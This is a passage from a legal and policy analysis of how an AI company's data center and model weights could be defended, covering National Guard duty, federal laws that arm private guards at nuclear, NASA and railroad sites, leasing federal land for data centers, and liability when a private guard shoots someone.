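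The executive branch has already taken a position that would help. In June, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had defended AI data centers in a Mississippi pollution lawsuit by arguing that national security requires them. That argument isn't a determination by the secretary of defense, but the government would find it awkward to contradict.

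The threat may be harder to establish. Ordinary burglars don't threaten the United States, even if the drives they steal are valuable. Iran's warnings in late 2026 came from a hostile state but concerned sites in the Middle East. Intelligence that a foreign service planned to raid the example site would meet the condition much more easily.

A governor who wants the money must describe the intended activities, explain why the Guard is needed and certify that the members will not be in federal service at the time. The secretary may cover pay, travel, equipment and similar expenses, but only from money the department already has for related purposes. Each member may serve for up to 180 days. The governor can extend that once, by 90 days, if the secretary agrees and the circumstances are extraordinary. PolicyRisk's *§904 Homeland Defense Duty*, a summary updated in September 2026, gives the same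 limits.

The limits apply to each member, so a state could keep a post staffed by replacing the soldiers. The readiness conditions are a greater obstacle to keeping it staffed for years. The duty must not harm the members' training, erode their military skills or interfere with their unit's military functions, and they must still attend their regular training. After any year in which the program operates, the secretary must report to Congress on what the Guard did, how much each state received and how the duty affected readiness.

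These sections of the U.S. Code provide money but not police powers. Guard members on this duty serve in Title 32 status, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't stop them from making arrests, but their power to arrest must come from state law. Anyone a Guard member negligently injured could generally sue the federal government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers members on this kind of duty.

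### Soldiers at nuclear plants and airports after September 2001

The nuclear deployments are the closest precedent for the example site, because private companies owned most of the plants and already had their own armed guards. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, 13 of the 31 states with nuclear plants posted Guard members at plant perimeters, at least temporarily. In Pennsylvania, they patrolled all five plants. Governors gave the orders. *Plant security re-examined and upgraded*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that New York's governor, George Pataki, sent soldiers with M16 rifles although he knew of no specific threat to any plant. He wanted them to strengthen security and relieve the police.

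The airport mission, which President George W. Bush requested, was much larger. The Guard first planned to post about 5,000 troops at 422 airports for four to six months, according to DVIDS's *National Guard Steps in to Help With Airport Security*. At the peak, nearly 9,000 were on duty at 442 airports. Major General Raymond Rees of the National Guard Bureau called the mission the first major operation under Title 32. Governors kept command while the federal government paid an estimated $150 million for six months, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Guard and Reserve Step Up* reported. The troops began at passenger checkpoints and later also patrolled perimeters and parking areas.

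Many of the soldiers were police officers in civilian life. The others needed some preparation, and airport troops took a Federal Aviation Administration course and a weapons refresher. At the Los Angeles airport they carried loaded M16s but had not needed to use them when Police Magazine visited, and most of the routine trouble came from drunk or angry passengers. Rees credited the Guard with deterring a possible attack. That may be true, but nobody knows whether anyone was planning one. These deployments also provide no evidence of how well Guard members would stop an armed raid.

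The airport mission was due to end on March 31, 2002, but Business Travel News' *National Guard To Remain At Airports Through May* reported that it would be extended by two months because the new federal screening force wasn't ready. In California, about 800 troops served at 30 airports for eight months at a cost of about $40 million, according to Glader's *National Guard troops leave California airports after months on duty* (2002). The work also displaced military training. A Hawaii artillery battalion that supported the mission didn't return its focus to training until June 2002, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *2001 Airport Security Mission*.

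The soldiers left the nuclear plants as governors grew more confident in other protection. OODA Loop's *Pa. Pulls 24-Hour Guard from Nuclear Power Plants* reported that Governor Edward Rendell, who took office in 2003, ended round-the-clock duty by the Guard and state police at Pennsylvania's five plants. Critics suspected that he wanted to save money. In April 2003 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, ordered plant owners to improve guard training and prepare for a revised set of threats, which gave governors less reason to keep soldiers there.

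California repeated the pattern in 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. Its governor called up the Guard on August 10, and AviationPros' *National Guard to Leave Calif. Airports* reported that about 600 members were leaving roughly a month later, after the federal screeners had added staff. Soldiers at airports and nuclear plants filled in while others strengthened a permanent force. No federal agency or regulator is yet responsible for building a permanent force at a data center, so a governor who sent the Guard there might find it hard to withdraw the soldiers.

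### Support for sending troops

No governor or federal official is known to have proposed or ordered Guard protection for data centers. Writing on data center defense has mostly suggested other measures. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) recommends that police chiefs and sheriffs take part in planning and that the industry help them train and prepare for emergencies.

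The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two professors at the US Naval War College, comes closer to proposing a military role. They expect the largest AI campuses to become strategic assets and urge defense planners to consider how to protect them from sabotage and military strikes, but they don't propose posting troops. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, its security analyst Emily Harding points out that technology companies "do not have their own armies or air defenses". She recommends that the government treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States, share more intelligence and perhaps help with insurance. She was writing after Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf, which soldiers with rifles could not have stopped.

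Governors have mainly been under pressure to restrain data centers. *‘This industry won’t have carte blanche’* (Aton, 2026) reported in September that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, had ordered a review of data centers' diesel generators and faster work on noise rules, while candidates of both parties were struggling to keep up with public opinion. A governor who posted soldiers at a company's data center would have to explain to voters worried about their electric bills why they should also pay to guard one of the country's richest industries.

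The company could offer to pay, but that would make the soldiers look like hired guards. In 2021 a private donor gave South Dakota $1 million toward sending its Guard to the Mexican border. Congress then banned privately funded Guard deployments across state lines, except in response to a major disaster or emergency. The ban doesn't cover Guard members serving within their own state, so the example site's owner could perhaps reimburse the state where the site is located, if state law allowed it.

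### An emergency post and a permanent one

The Guard is most useful against a specific threat that is expected to pass. If the FBI warned of a planned raid on the example site, the governor could call up a military police unit on state active duty and then ask the Pentagon to take over the cost. The soldiers would probably patrol the fence and the access road while the company's contract guards kept checking badges. Posting soldiers in the data hall would make little sense, because they would not know the building and the company would not have vetted them. They would have better weapons than the contract guards and, in some states, full police powers, though only within the state.

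The company would not command the National Guard unit posted at its data center. The governor could move the unit to a flood or a wildfire, and the president could call it into federal service for a war, which may be the same war that has put the data center in danger. Calling up Guard members who work as police officers could also take them away from the local departments that answer the site's alarms.

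Keeping 20 soldiers at a permanent post around the clock would take at least 84, if each worked 40 hours a week. With 180-day tours, the state would need about 170 Guard members a year for one campus, before allowing for leave or training. Most would learn little that their units need in war, and the Pentagon would have to keep finding that the duty did not erode their skills. Employers and families would also have to accept the absences, even though a full-time guard force could do the job.

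Using regular soldiers would avoid the conflict with civilian jobs, but the legal problem would remain as long as the site stayed private and the country was not under attack. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, that the Army has offered to lease land at nine bases for commercial data centers. Using that land would mean moving the weights to an Army base.

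Soldiers posted at a data center would also encounter protesters more often than trained attackers. A contract guard who mishandles a demonstration embarrasses the company, but a soldier with a rifle who makes the same mistake could turn a local dispute over noise and water into a national one. During a short emergency, a governor can reduce that risk by keeping soldiers back from the public road and leaving demonstrators to the police. Keeping soldiers and demonstrators apart would be much harder over several years of protests.

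## Which federal laws already arm privately employed guards?

At least six federal laws arm privately employed people or give them police powers, but none covers the guards at the example site. Three of these laws protect federal property, and one protects federally licensed nuclear sites. The other two, which cover railroads and airline cockpits, are the most encouraging for an AI company because in them Congress let private employees use public powers to protect private property.

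### Contractor guards at the Energy Department's nuclear sites

Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy arm guards employed by its contractors, or by subcontractors "at any tier", and give them arrest power. The department must consider the guns necessary for "the common defense and security". The U.S. Code still refers to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the department took over in the 1970s.

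These guards may arrest someone without a warrant for a federal offense committed in front of them, or for a federal felony if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. A contractor guard may make these arrests only while the suspect is in the area of the offense or in direct flight from it. The guard could therefore chase thieves out of the gate and arrest them on the public road, but not at a motel the next day.

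The department's rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*, limit the power to certain offenses. These include sabotage, theft of government property, some explosives crimes and trespass on the department's installations, but not theft of trade secrets. So a guard who caught someone taking a contractor's private research would need another source of authority, such as citizen's arrest under state law. After any arrest, the guard must hand the suspect to federal agents or local police as soon as practicable, and may question the suspect only for safety or security reasons or with the investigators' permission.

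The department gives guards who are federal employees slightly more authority than guards who work for its contractors. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2015), it added assaults on federal officers to the list, but only for federal employees. It wanted the change for the federal agents who escort nuclear weapons and materials.

The department's rules on deadly force are more permissive than those for any other guards in this comparison. A guard may shoot if that reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon or of larger quantities of nuclear material, even if the thief is not threatening anyone at the time. A guard may also shoot to stop the escape of someone who has committed such a theft or has put lives in imminent danger. The department reasons that these crimes themselves pose a significant threat of death.

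The same rules apply to guards who protect classified matter, but they don't allow guards to shoot someone for stealing secrets. Model weights are information, so they are more like a classified file than plutonium. Guards protecting weights under these rules could shoot at raiders who had shot at them, but not at a burglar who had threatened nobody and was leaving with the weights on a drive.

### Why section 161k excludes the example site

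Contractor guards must be protecting "property under the jurisdiction of the United States" at facilities "owned by or contracted to the United States", or property on its way to or from such facilities. The example site meets neither part of this condition, because the company owns the weights, the machines and the campus, and no agency has a contract for any of them.

The guards' arrest power would not cover an intruder who stole the company's drives. It covers only crimes under the Atomic Energy Act and under laws about federal property in the custody of the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or their contractors. A lawyer could argue that everything inside the country is "under the jurisdiction of the United States," but that reading would leave the phrase with almost no purpose, and it would not widen the arrest power.

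The building can be privately owned, because a facility only has to be "contracted to" the government. If the Energy Department hired the company to store a government-owned copy of a model, the department could perhaps arm the guards who protected that copy. Stealing that copy would be theft of government property, which is on the list of offenses. The law would still not cover the company's own copy in the next rack. That copy would also not be covered if the Federal Protective Service guarded the site.

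### Heavier weapons for licensed nuclear plants

Guards at privately owned nuclear plants are in a position closer to that of the guards at the example site. Congress added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act in 2005. It allows the NRC to authorize machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and large-capacity magazines for a plant's guards, despite state bans and several federal ones, including the 1986 ban on newer machine guns.

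The text of Section 161A in the U.S. Code gives guards no arrest power and no new permission to shoot. The NRC's security rules require plants to train guards to meet force with force, and they permit deadly force to defend people or where other law allows it. A guard may therefore fire a machine gun only when firing a pistol would also be allowed.

Section 161A took years to put into practice, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023). It took effect only in 2009, when the NRC published guidelines that the attorney general had approved. The NRC approved the first application in September 2015, ten years after Congress passed the law, and its permanent rule took effect in April 2023. By then eight license holders at seven sites had approval to override gun laws, but not the further approval needed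 for machine guns and short-barreled weapons. The approvals covered plants in New York and California, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Trumps Local Authorities, Authorizes Weapons for Nuclear Plant Security*, but a data center in either state must follow the local gun laws.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws* sets strict conditions on the heavier weapons. The plant's license holder must register the weapons in its own name, not the security contractor's, and count them every month. Its application must assess the danger to neighbors from both accidental and deliberate fire. The weapons may leave the site only for training, repair or escorting shipments, so the guards could not take them off site to chase thieves. These conditions were still in force in July 2026, although President Trump had ordered the NRC in May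 2025 to revise its reactor security rules and reduce unnecessary burdens.

If an AI company put a reactor on its campus, section 161A might let the reactor's guards carry machine guns but leave the data hall's guards with handguns. The current rule covers only reactors, stocks of weapons-usable material, and the storage and transport of spent fuel. The statute also covers "other property" that a license holder owns or possesses, if the NRC decides that the property is significant to the common defense and security. A company that held the reactor's license itself could argue that its weights qualify, but this would be a stretch, because the weapons must serve the NRC's duties, which concern nuclear safety and security.

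### NASA and the oil reserve

Congress allowed NASA to arm its contractors' guards when it created the agency in 1958, and to give them arrest power in 1988. Guards who will have arrest power take a 152-hour course, just under four weeks at 40 hours a week, according to the *Federal Arrest Authority Basic Program* page of FLETA, the body that accredits federal law enforcement training.

NASA's guards can arrest for a wider range of crimes than the Energy Department's. Under the NASA statutes in the U.S. Code, they can arrest for any federal offense they see and any federal felony they have reasonable grounds to suspect, which would include stealing trade secrets. But they may make arrests only while protecting property that the government owns, leases or controls, at facilities owned by or contracted to NASA. The statutes have no provision for pursuit, so a guard who followed a thief off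 the site would have a weaker claim to arrest authority than one acting under section 161k.

NASA's rules on shooting are much stricter than the Energy Department's. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Programs; Arrest Authority and Use of Force by NASA Security Force* allows deadly force only against someone who poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Guards may not shoot solely to stop a suspect from escaping or to disable a vehicle. A guard who fires a weapon on duty is suspended with pay or moved to unarmed work while a NASA-appointed investigator looks into the shooting.

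The Strategic Petroleum Reserve is crude oil that the government stores along the Gulf Coast for supply emergencies. The Energy Department runs it and already had section 161k, but it asked Congress for a separate law to arm the reserve's guards. GAO's *Oil Reserves* supported the proposal and recommended that it explicitly name contractors and subcontractors. Congress did so in *Public Law 100-531* (1988). If the department needed a new law for oil that the government owned, an agency would have a hard time applying an existing law to a company's model.

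Congress also gave the reserve's guards a new federal crime to enforce. Anyone who willfully breaks the department's rules on entering the reserve or bringing in weapons can go to jail for up to a year. Climbing into a private data center is normally a state offense. Without a similar provision, a guard there who could arrest only for federal crimes might have to wait until the intruder tried to steal or damage something.

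The oil guards' rules in the Code of Federal Regulations allow deadly force only to protect people, not the oil. A guard involved in a firearms incident loses the gun and the arrest power until an investigation ends. Like NASA's rules, these rules include a disclaimer that nobody can enforce them in court, so a person whom a guard wrongly shot would have to prove a violation of some other law.

### Railroad police

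Railroad police officers are private employees who have full police powers and mainly protect private property. Pennsylvania gave them statewide authority in 1865, and other states followed. The *Railroad Police Fact Sheet* (2025) from the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, describes today's officers as certified police who can investigate and make arrests on and off railroad property.

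Railroad police get their basic authority from a state, which must first certify or commission them as police officers. A 1990 federal statute extends that authority across state lines. Under the current U.S. Code, an officer may enforce the law in any jurisdiction where the railroad owns property, with the powers of a local police officer. The officer may use those powers only to protect the railroad's employees, passengers, property or cargo, or people and material moving by rail that are "vital to the national defense". Since 2015, the officer may work for the railroad under a contract rather than as a direct employee.

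Federal supervision is light. A railroad must notify each state where an officer commissioned elsewhere will work. Under an older edition of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the officer's powers in that state began when the state received the notice. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026), published in April, cites 525 railroad police commissions a year and estimates that the paperwork takes the whole industry about 15 hours a year. The states that commission and train the officers therefore do most of the public oversight, and the railroads direct the daily work.

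A federal law on this model would do little for a single campus. If the state commissioned the example site's guards as police, they would already have the arrest power they needed there, and if it refused, the federal law would not help them. The law would be more useful to a company with data centers in several states, which could move experienced officers between them without waiting for new commissions.

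### Armed airline pilots

After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a program to arm airline pilots. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deputizes volunteer pilots as federal law enforcement officers to defend the cockpit against hijackers and other violent criminals. The airline employs the pilot and usually owns or leases the aircraft, so the program does not require officers to be on the federal payroll or to protect federal property.

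The statute bases pilots' training on that of federal air marshals, the armed officers who travel among passengers. A pilot must shoot about as well as a marshal, keep control of the gun at all times and learn when less than lethal force is appropriate. TSA provides the training, supervision and equipment free of charge but doesn't pay the pilots. It gives preference to pilots who are former soldiers or police officers. Airlines may not punish pilots for volunteering.

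Pilots receive very narrow powers. TSA decides when they may use force, including lethal force, to defend the cockpit. Its procedures must keep the gun in the cockpit during a disturbance in the cabin. The statute does not explicitly grant any power of arrest. If an accidental shot injures or kills someone on board and TSA finds that the pilot was negligent, it must revoke the pilot's deputation. If TSA's own training or procedures were at fault, it may suspend the program until it fixes them.

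Under the law, the airline is not liable for damages when a pilot uses a gun or fails to use it. The pilot is liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. An injured passenger can sue the federal government, which must treat the pilot as its employee for that purpose. Senator Cotton's drone bill does not provide for such a claim.

### How the laws compare

"No clause" in the last column means that the statute leaves liability to other law.

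| Law | Employer | Property protected | Weapons | Arrest | Deadly force | Supervisor | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 161k | Energy Department contractor or subcontractor | Property under US jurisdiction at facilities owned by or contracted to the US, or in transit | Firearms | Listed federal offenses; suspect must be in the area or in direct flight | To protect people, nuclear weapons and larger amounts of nuclear material; to stop some escapes | Energy Department | No clause |
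| Section 161A | Nuclear license holder or its contractor | Designated nuclear sites and material | Can include machine guns | None | No new power | NRC | No clause |
| NASA statutes | NASA contractor or subcontractor | Federal property at facilities owned by or contracted to NASA | Firearms | Federal offenses the guard sees; suspected federal felonies | Only against imminent danger to people | NASA | No clause |
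| Petroleum reserve statute | Energy Department contractor or subcontractor | The reserve, its facilities and people there | Firearms | Federal offenses the guard sees; suspected felons in or fleeing the area | Only to protect people | Energy Department | No clause |
| Railroad police statute | Railroad, directly or by contract | Railroad's people, property and cargo | Left to other law | Same as local police | Left to other law | Commissioning state and railroad | No clause |
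| Armed pilots statute | Airline | Cockpit | Firearms of an approved type | None stated | In defense of the cockpit, under TSA rules | TSA | Airline immune; pilot liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct; government can be sued |

### Federal property, federal licenses and the two exceptions

Where Congress has let an agency arm its contractors' guards, the agency has strong control because it is responsible for the property, decides who carries a gun and can replace the contractor. The NRC has comparable control over a private plant because it can withdraw permission for the weapons and take action against the plant's license. No agency has either kind of control over the example site, because Congress has not created a license for AI developers and the government has no contract with the guards' employer that it could cancel.

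The railroad and pilot laws are exceptions to this pattern, although the government regulates both industries closely. Congress had a practical reason for each exception. A train passes through many police jurisdictions in a day, and nobody can call the police to an aircraft in flight. A data center stays in one county, where the sheriff has full authority, so a member of Congress could fairly ask why its guards need police powers too. The company's best answer is that thieves may need only a few minutes in the data hall. That answer is much less convincing for a campus near a police station than for a remote one half an hour from the nearest deputy.

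Neither exception lets private guards shoot simply to prevent a theft. Only the Energy Department's nuclear rules do, on the reasoning that the stolen object could kill people. Supporters of similar rules for weights would have to show that a stolen model could also lead to deaths, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The model's price or importance to the economy would not be enough. Even if they showed this, opponents would object that stolen weapons designs could also lead to deaths, yet the department does not let guards shoot simply to prevent their theft.

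## Would moving the weights to a government site settle the matter?

Moving the weights to a nuclear site or a military base would put them behind a fence that armed guards with arrest power already patrol, but it would not settle who may defend the building that holds them. A company that leases federal land and builds its own data center there still owns the building, the machines and the weights, and the laws that let the site's guards carry weapons mostly concern government property.

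### Private data centers on federal land

In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). Progress since then has been uneven.

The Department of Energy started with Idaho, where it offered about 44,000 acres in September 2025 to companies that would pay for, build and run their own projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The department is not known to have picked a developer for the Idaho land. It also received proposals for Oak Ridge, but by August 2026 it was turning them down for the time being, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment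 in Oak Ridge*.

Savannah River and Paducah are further along. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award and that any agreement would depend on safety and security evaluations. The same month, the department chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah. The department expects construction to finish in 2031 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

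The largest project is at a site that was not among the four, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt campus, and OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years. But Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that it was unclear whether OpenAI's buildings would stand on the federal site. SB Energy's permit applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, where it planned to begin construction in October. In late August the Energy Department had yet to complete and sign leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. In November, Pike County (2026) published a draft term sheet that describes up to 17 buildings "at and around" the Portsmouth site, but the county had not yet reached a final agreement with SB Energy.

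The military has its own program. *以土地换算力* (李), a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting, describes two data center projects that the Army conditionally approved in March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army expected the first to start operating in fiscal year 2027 and the second in 2029. In November it offered land at nine more bases on 25-year leases that could be extended. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

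### What the terms say about guards

In its announcements for Idaho, Paducah and Savannah River, the Energy Department did not say who would guard the tenant's building. According to a procurement website's summary of NNSA's *Request for Proposals* for Savannah River, the tenant's employees would need badges to enter the site but would not need security clearances to work in the tenant's own buildings. That suggests NNSA means to control entry to the site and let the tenant control entry to the data center.

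The department might also sell security services. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a note on the Idaho terms by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the department has encouraged tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory. A tenant could ask for guards under such a contract, but paying the guards would not give them federal authority over private property.

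Savannah River's guards already work for a contractor. The Department of Energy's *Statement of Work* (2019) for the security company Centerra required armed officers around the clock, with arrest power and permission to use deadly force when necessary. They had a special response team, helicopters and dogs. Their job was to protect nuclear material, secret information and "Government owned or leased property", and the government neither owns nor leases a tenant's data center. The contract mentions tenants only as parties the guards must coordinate with. The Department of Energy (2020) described the work in the same terms when it prepared to extend Centerra's contract into 2021.

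The contract's list of protected places included a university conference center and any future sites that might need protection "as directed by the Contracting Officer", so an official could probably have added a data center by letter. But a contract only determines where guards work. Their federal powers would still have come from section 161k, which lets the department arm its contractors' guards.

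### The law of the ground

The federal government needs more than ownership to replace state law on its land. Land becomes a federal enclave when the state gives up some or all of its lawmaking power there, either by consenting to the federal purchase or by ceding the power separately. Since 1940, a federal agency has also had to accept that power formally, and courts presume it has not until it files a notice. A single base can therefore contain parcels with different legal status.

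| Status of the land | Criminal law that applies | Who can police it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive federal jurisdiction | Federal law, which borrows state offenses to fill gaps | Federal officers; local police generally only by agreement |
| Concurrent jurisdiction | Federal and state law | Both |
| Federal ownership only | State law, plus federal laws that protect federal property | Local police, and federal officers within their statutes |

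Some states have ceded only partial jurisdiction, keeping certain powers such as taxation. A company should find out the jurisdictional status of its exact plot before it signs a lease, because that status determines whether the county sheriff can respond to a burglary and whether a state police commission carries any authority there. State authority evidently matters even at a nuclear weapons site, since Centerra's law enforcement officers at Savannah River also had to be South Carolina constables and investigate violations of state law.

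Trespass law is stronger on federal sites than on a private campus. The Energy Department may ban unauthorized entry to its property and post notices of the ban, and anyone who willfully enters a fenced area can be jailed for up to a year. Anyone who enters a military base for a forbidden purpose, or returns after being ordered to stay out, can be jailed for up to six months. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the military trespass law to part of a California Air Force base with a public road easement, holding that the government did not need exclusive possession of the land. By the same reasoning, a plot on a base may remain part of the base after the Army leases it to a data center company, though a lease gives up more control than a road easement does.

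The same rules restrict the company's own guards. The Energy Department bans unauthorized weapons on its posted property, and a military base's commander decides who may carry a gun there, so the company would need permission from the department or the commander to arm anyone on the site.

Long leases of military land usually rest on 10 U.S.C. 2667, which lets a military department lease out land it controls but does not currently need. A lease may exceed five years only if the department's secretary finds a longer term will promote national defense or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, and payment in kind can include protecting property under the secretary's control. A data center company could therefore pay part of its rent by funding more guards for the base, but the statute does not require those guards, or anyone else, to protect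 the company's building.

### The outer fence and the tenant's door

Guards at an Energy Department site have clear authority at the outer fence, because the land belongs to the United States and trespassing on it is one of the offenses for which the department's contractor guards may make arrests. They could stop raiders miles from the data center. On a military base, civilian police appointed under 10 U.S.C. 2672 could do the same. Soldiers could too, because securing a military base serves a military purpose, which the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't forbid.

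It is harder to tell whether Section 161k covers guards at the tenant's door. The section applies to guards who protect property "under the jurisdiction of the United States" at facilities "owned by or contracted to the United States". The data center meets the facility requirement if "facility" means the whole nuclear site, which the federal government owns, but not if it means the individual building, which the company owns.

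Leasing government land to a company does not easily make the company's building "contracted to" the government, because the company keeps the use of what it builds. The argument that it is contracted is stronger if the company also promises the government computing power. The Army plans to take computing capacity in return for its land at Fort Bliss and Dugway, according to 李. Section 161k does not apply on Army bases, but the Energy Department could make a similar deal at its own sites. It could then reasonably claim that at least the machines reserved for its work were contracted to it.

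The company's best textual argument is based on the word "jurisdiction" in section 161k. The parallel law for NASA, the U.S. Code's *Permission to carry firearms*, covers contractors' guards who protect "property owned by the United States". "Jurisdiction" is broader, so section 161k might cover private property in a place that the federal government controls, especially an exclusive enclave. This reading is more plausible for a data center at Savannah River than for the example site, which is on ordinary private land.

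Even if a court accepted that argument, section 161k wouldn't let the guards arrest someone just for stealing the company's drives. Suppose the example site's owner moved its weights to a leased plot at Savannah River, and the same armed intruders came. They would commit federal trespass at the outer fence, and guards could probably chase them into the data hall and arrest them there. An employee with a valid badge who walked out with one of the company's drives would not be trespassing, so a guard who caught her would have to rely on a state constable's commission or citizen's arrest.

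So a privately owned building on leased land probably does not qualify for the site guards' full protection. No known court ruling addresses the question, and a general counsel at the Energy Department might take a more generous view in an emergency.

The government could remove most of the doubt by owning the building and renting space in it to the company. The guards would then clearly be protecting a federal facility, and raiders who broke down its doors would be damaging federal property. The weights would remain private, so theft by an insider would still fall outside the guards' list of offenses. Lenders might also object, since a developer can't offer a building it doesn't own as security for a loan. That could matter at Paducah, where private investors are supposed to put up more than $100 billion.

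### What the company would gain

The most valuable gain is an armed force that already exists. Savannah River has teams that plan for an armed terrorist attack, while the example site's owner would have to recruit, train and equip its own. The controlled land is nearly as useful, because an intruder who must cross a guarded boundary and several miles of federal land is easier to notice than one who can park on a public road beside the fence. Congress has also given the Energy Department power to stop drones that threaten sites where it stores or uses weapons-grade nuclear material, though a data center far from that material might not benefit.

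The site's rules on force are detailed and guards train on them, which should reduce mistakes. But the special permission they give to shoot thieves doesn't cover people stealing model weights, so the rules would help less than a company might expect.

The guards would also have other priorities. Centerra's contract organized them around "the most valuable Departmental assets", and no commander would pull guards away from plutonium to answer a tenant's alarm. A clever attacker might even set off the data center's alarm as a diversion. Savannah River also covers 310 square miles, so a patrol would take about 18 minutes to cross it at 60 miles an hour, well over the 5 minutes that the SL5 draft allows for open storage. The company would therefore need a guard post at the data center itself, which means paying for more officers and again raises the question of what they may do at the door.

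### Power, distance and the copies elsewhere

Tenants on federal land have to arrange their own electricity. At its Idaho site, the Energy Department won't give tenants access to its power network, its water rights or a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells. The Army rejects proposals for a data center without a power plant. It also wants tenants to be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). These demands suit a company that was already planning a new campus, but the owner of the example site would have to build a second campus and wait years to use it.

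Researchers wouldn't need to live near a remote site, because they can work over a network from a distant office. But every connection gives a hacker a possible way in, and guards can't watch it. If the company cut the connections, its researchers would have to move to the site or travel there, and some would rather change employers than move to Dugway, in the Utah desert.

The most serious limit is that a company runs its popular models in many places at once. Customers expect quick answers, and no single campus has enough chips to serve them all, so the company keeps copies of the weights in commercial data centers around the country and sometimes abroad. Moving one copy to a nuclear site would leave the others where they were, and a thief would target whichever building was easiest to steal from.

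Colocation therefore makes most sense for weights that the company doesn't yet serve to the public, such as a model still in training or one it has decided not to release. It could keep those on federal land and move a model to ordinary data centers only when it was ready to accept the greater risk of theft. The same campus would also have to hold the training chips, and the Portsmouth campus might not lie entirely on federal land. If some of OpenAI's buildings stood on the old plant site and others on private land next to it, a guard's powers could differ from one building to the next.

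### The landlord's leverage

The government would control the land where a company kept its most valuable asset. Under section 2667, a military lease must let the secretary revoke it at any time unless the secretary finds that omitting this clause will promote national defense or the public interest. Banks would be reluctant to finance a data center on those terms, so a large developer would insist on that finding. Even then, the commander could decide who entered the base. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Navy bar a cook at a privately run cafeteria from a base on security grounds without a hearing. An AI company with many foreign engineers could have some of its best people barred in the same way.

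NNSA has asked for some control over its tenants. According to the summary of its request for Savannah River, they must be American companies with majority domestic ownership and pass a review of foreign influence. A company that later fell out with the administration, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, would have to worry about losing its lease as well as its government contracts. People who fear state control of AI would see placing the leading models on government land as a further danger.

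The government has good reasons for its caution. A data center brings thousands of strangers onto land where the government keeps dangerous material or trains soldiers. The Paducah project is expected to need about 8,000 construction workers. An agency that let these workers in without screening would weaken the site's security to improve the tenant's. The agency also has to explain the arrangement to neighbors. In an August poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) reported that local officials may be unable to stop those on bases.

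The company and the government can negotiate much of this before they sign the leases. A company could ask for a fixed term, a right to appeal when the landlord excludes an employee, and a guard post at its door with a written response time. The government could ask the company to pay for the post and to accept vetting for anyone who enters the data hall. A lease cannot grant arrest power over private drives, because only a legislature can do that.

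## Who answers when a privately employed guard with police powers shoots someone?

The guard and the company that employs him usually pay for a wrongful shooting, unless the law treats him as a federal employee. If his police powers come from a state, the victim can also sue him for violating the Constitution. The victim generally can't bring that claim against a guard with federal powers, and a state may find it harder to prosecute him.

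Suppose protesters have gathered outside the example site on the night of the raid, and one climbs the fence to film. A guard sees someone running from the data hall with a bag, shouts a warning and fires, badly injuring the runner. The bag holds either a stolen drive or a camera, and the runner was unarmed and threatening nobody when the guard fired. The guard might be an ordinary contract guard, a contract guard with a state police commission, a contract guard with federal arrest power, or an officer employed by the federal government.

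### An ordinary private guard

State law governs nearly everything about a shooting by an ordinary guard. If the guard shoots someone who is running away, that person can sue for battery and negligence, and the guard would struggle to persuade a jury that he fired to protect anyone's life.

The guard's employer generally has to pay for wrongs he commits in the course of his work, even if it hired and trained him well. California requires guard companies to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance, but a young victim with permanent injuries could win more than that. The victim's lawyer would therefore look for a reason to sue the AI company too, such as that it chose the contractor carelessly or told guards to let nobody leave with a bag. A thief would have a weaker claim than a protester. In California, for example, a thief convicted of a felony can't recover damages for injuries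 caused by a guard's negligence during the crime or the escape.

The county prosecutor can charge the guard with assault, or with manslaughter or murder if the runner dies. The guard has the same defenses as anyone else who fires a gun.

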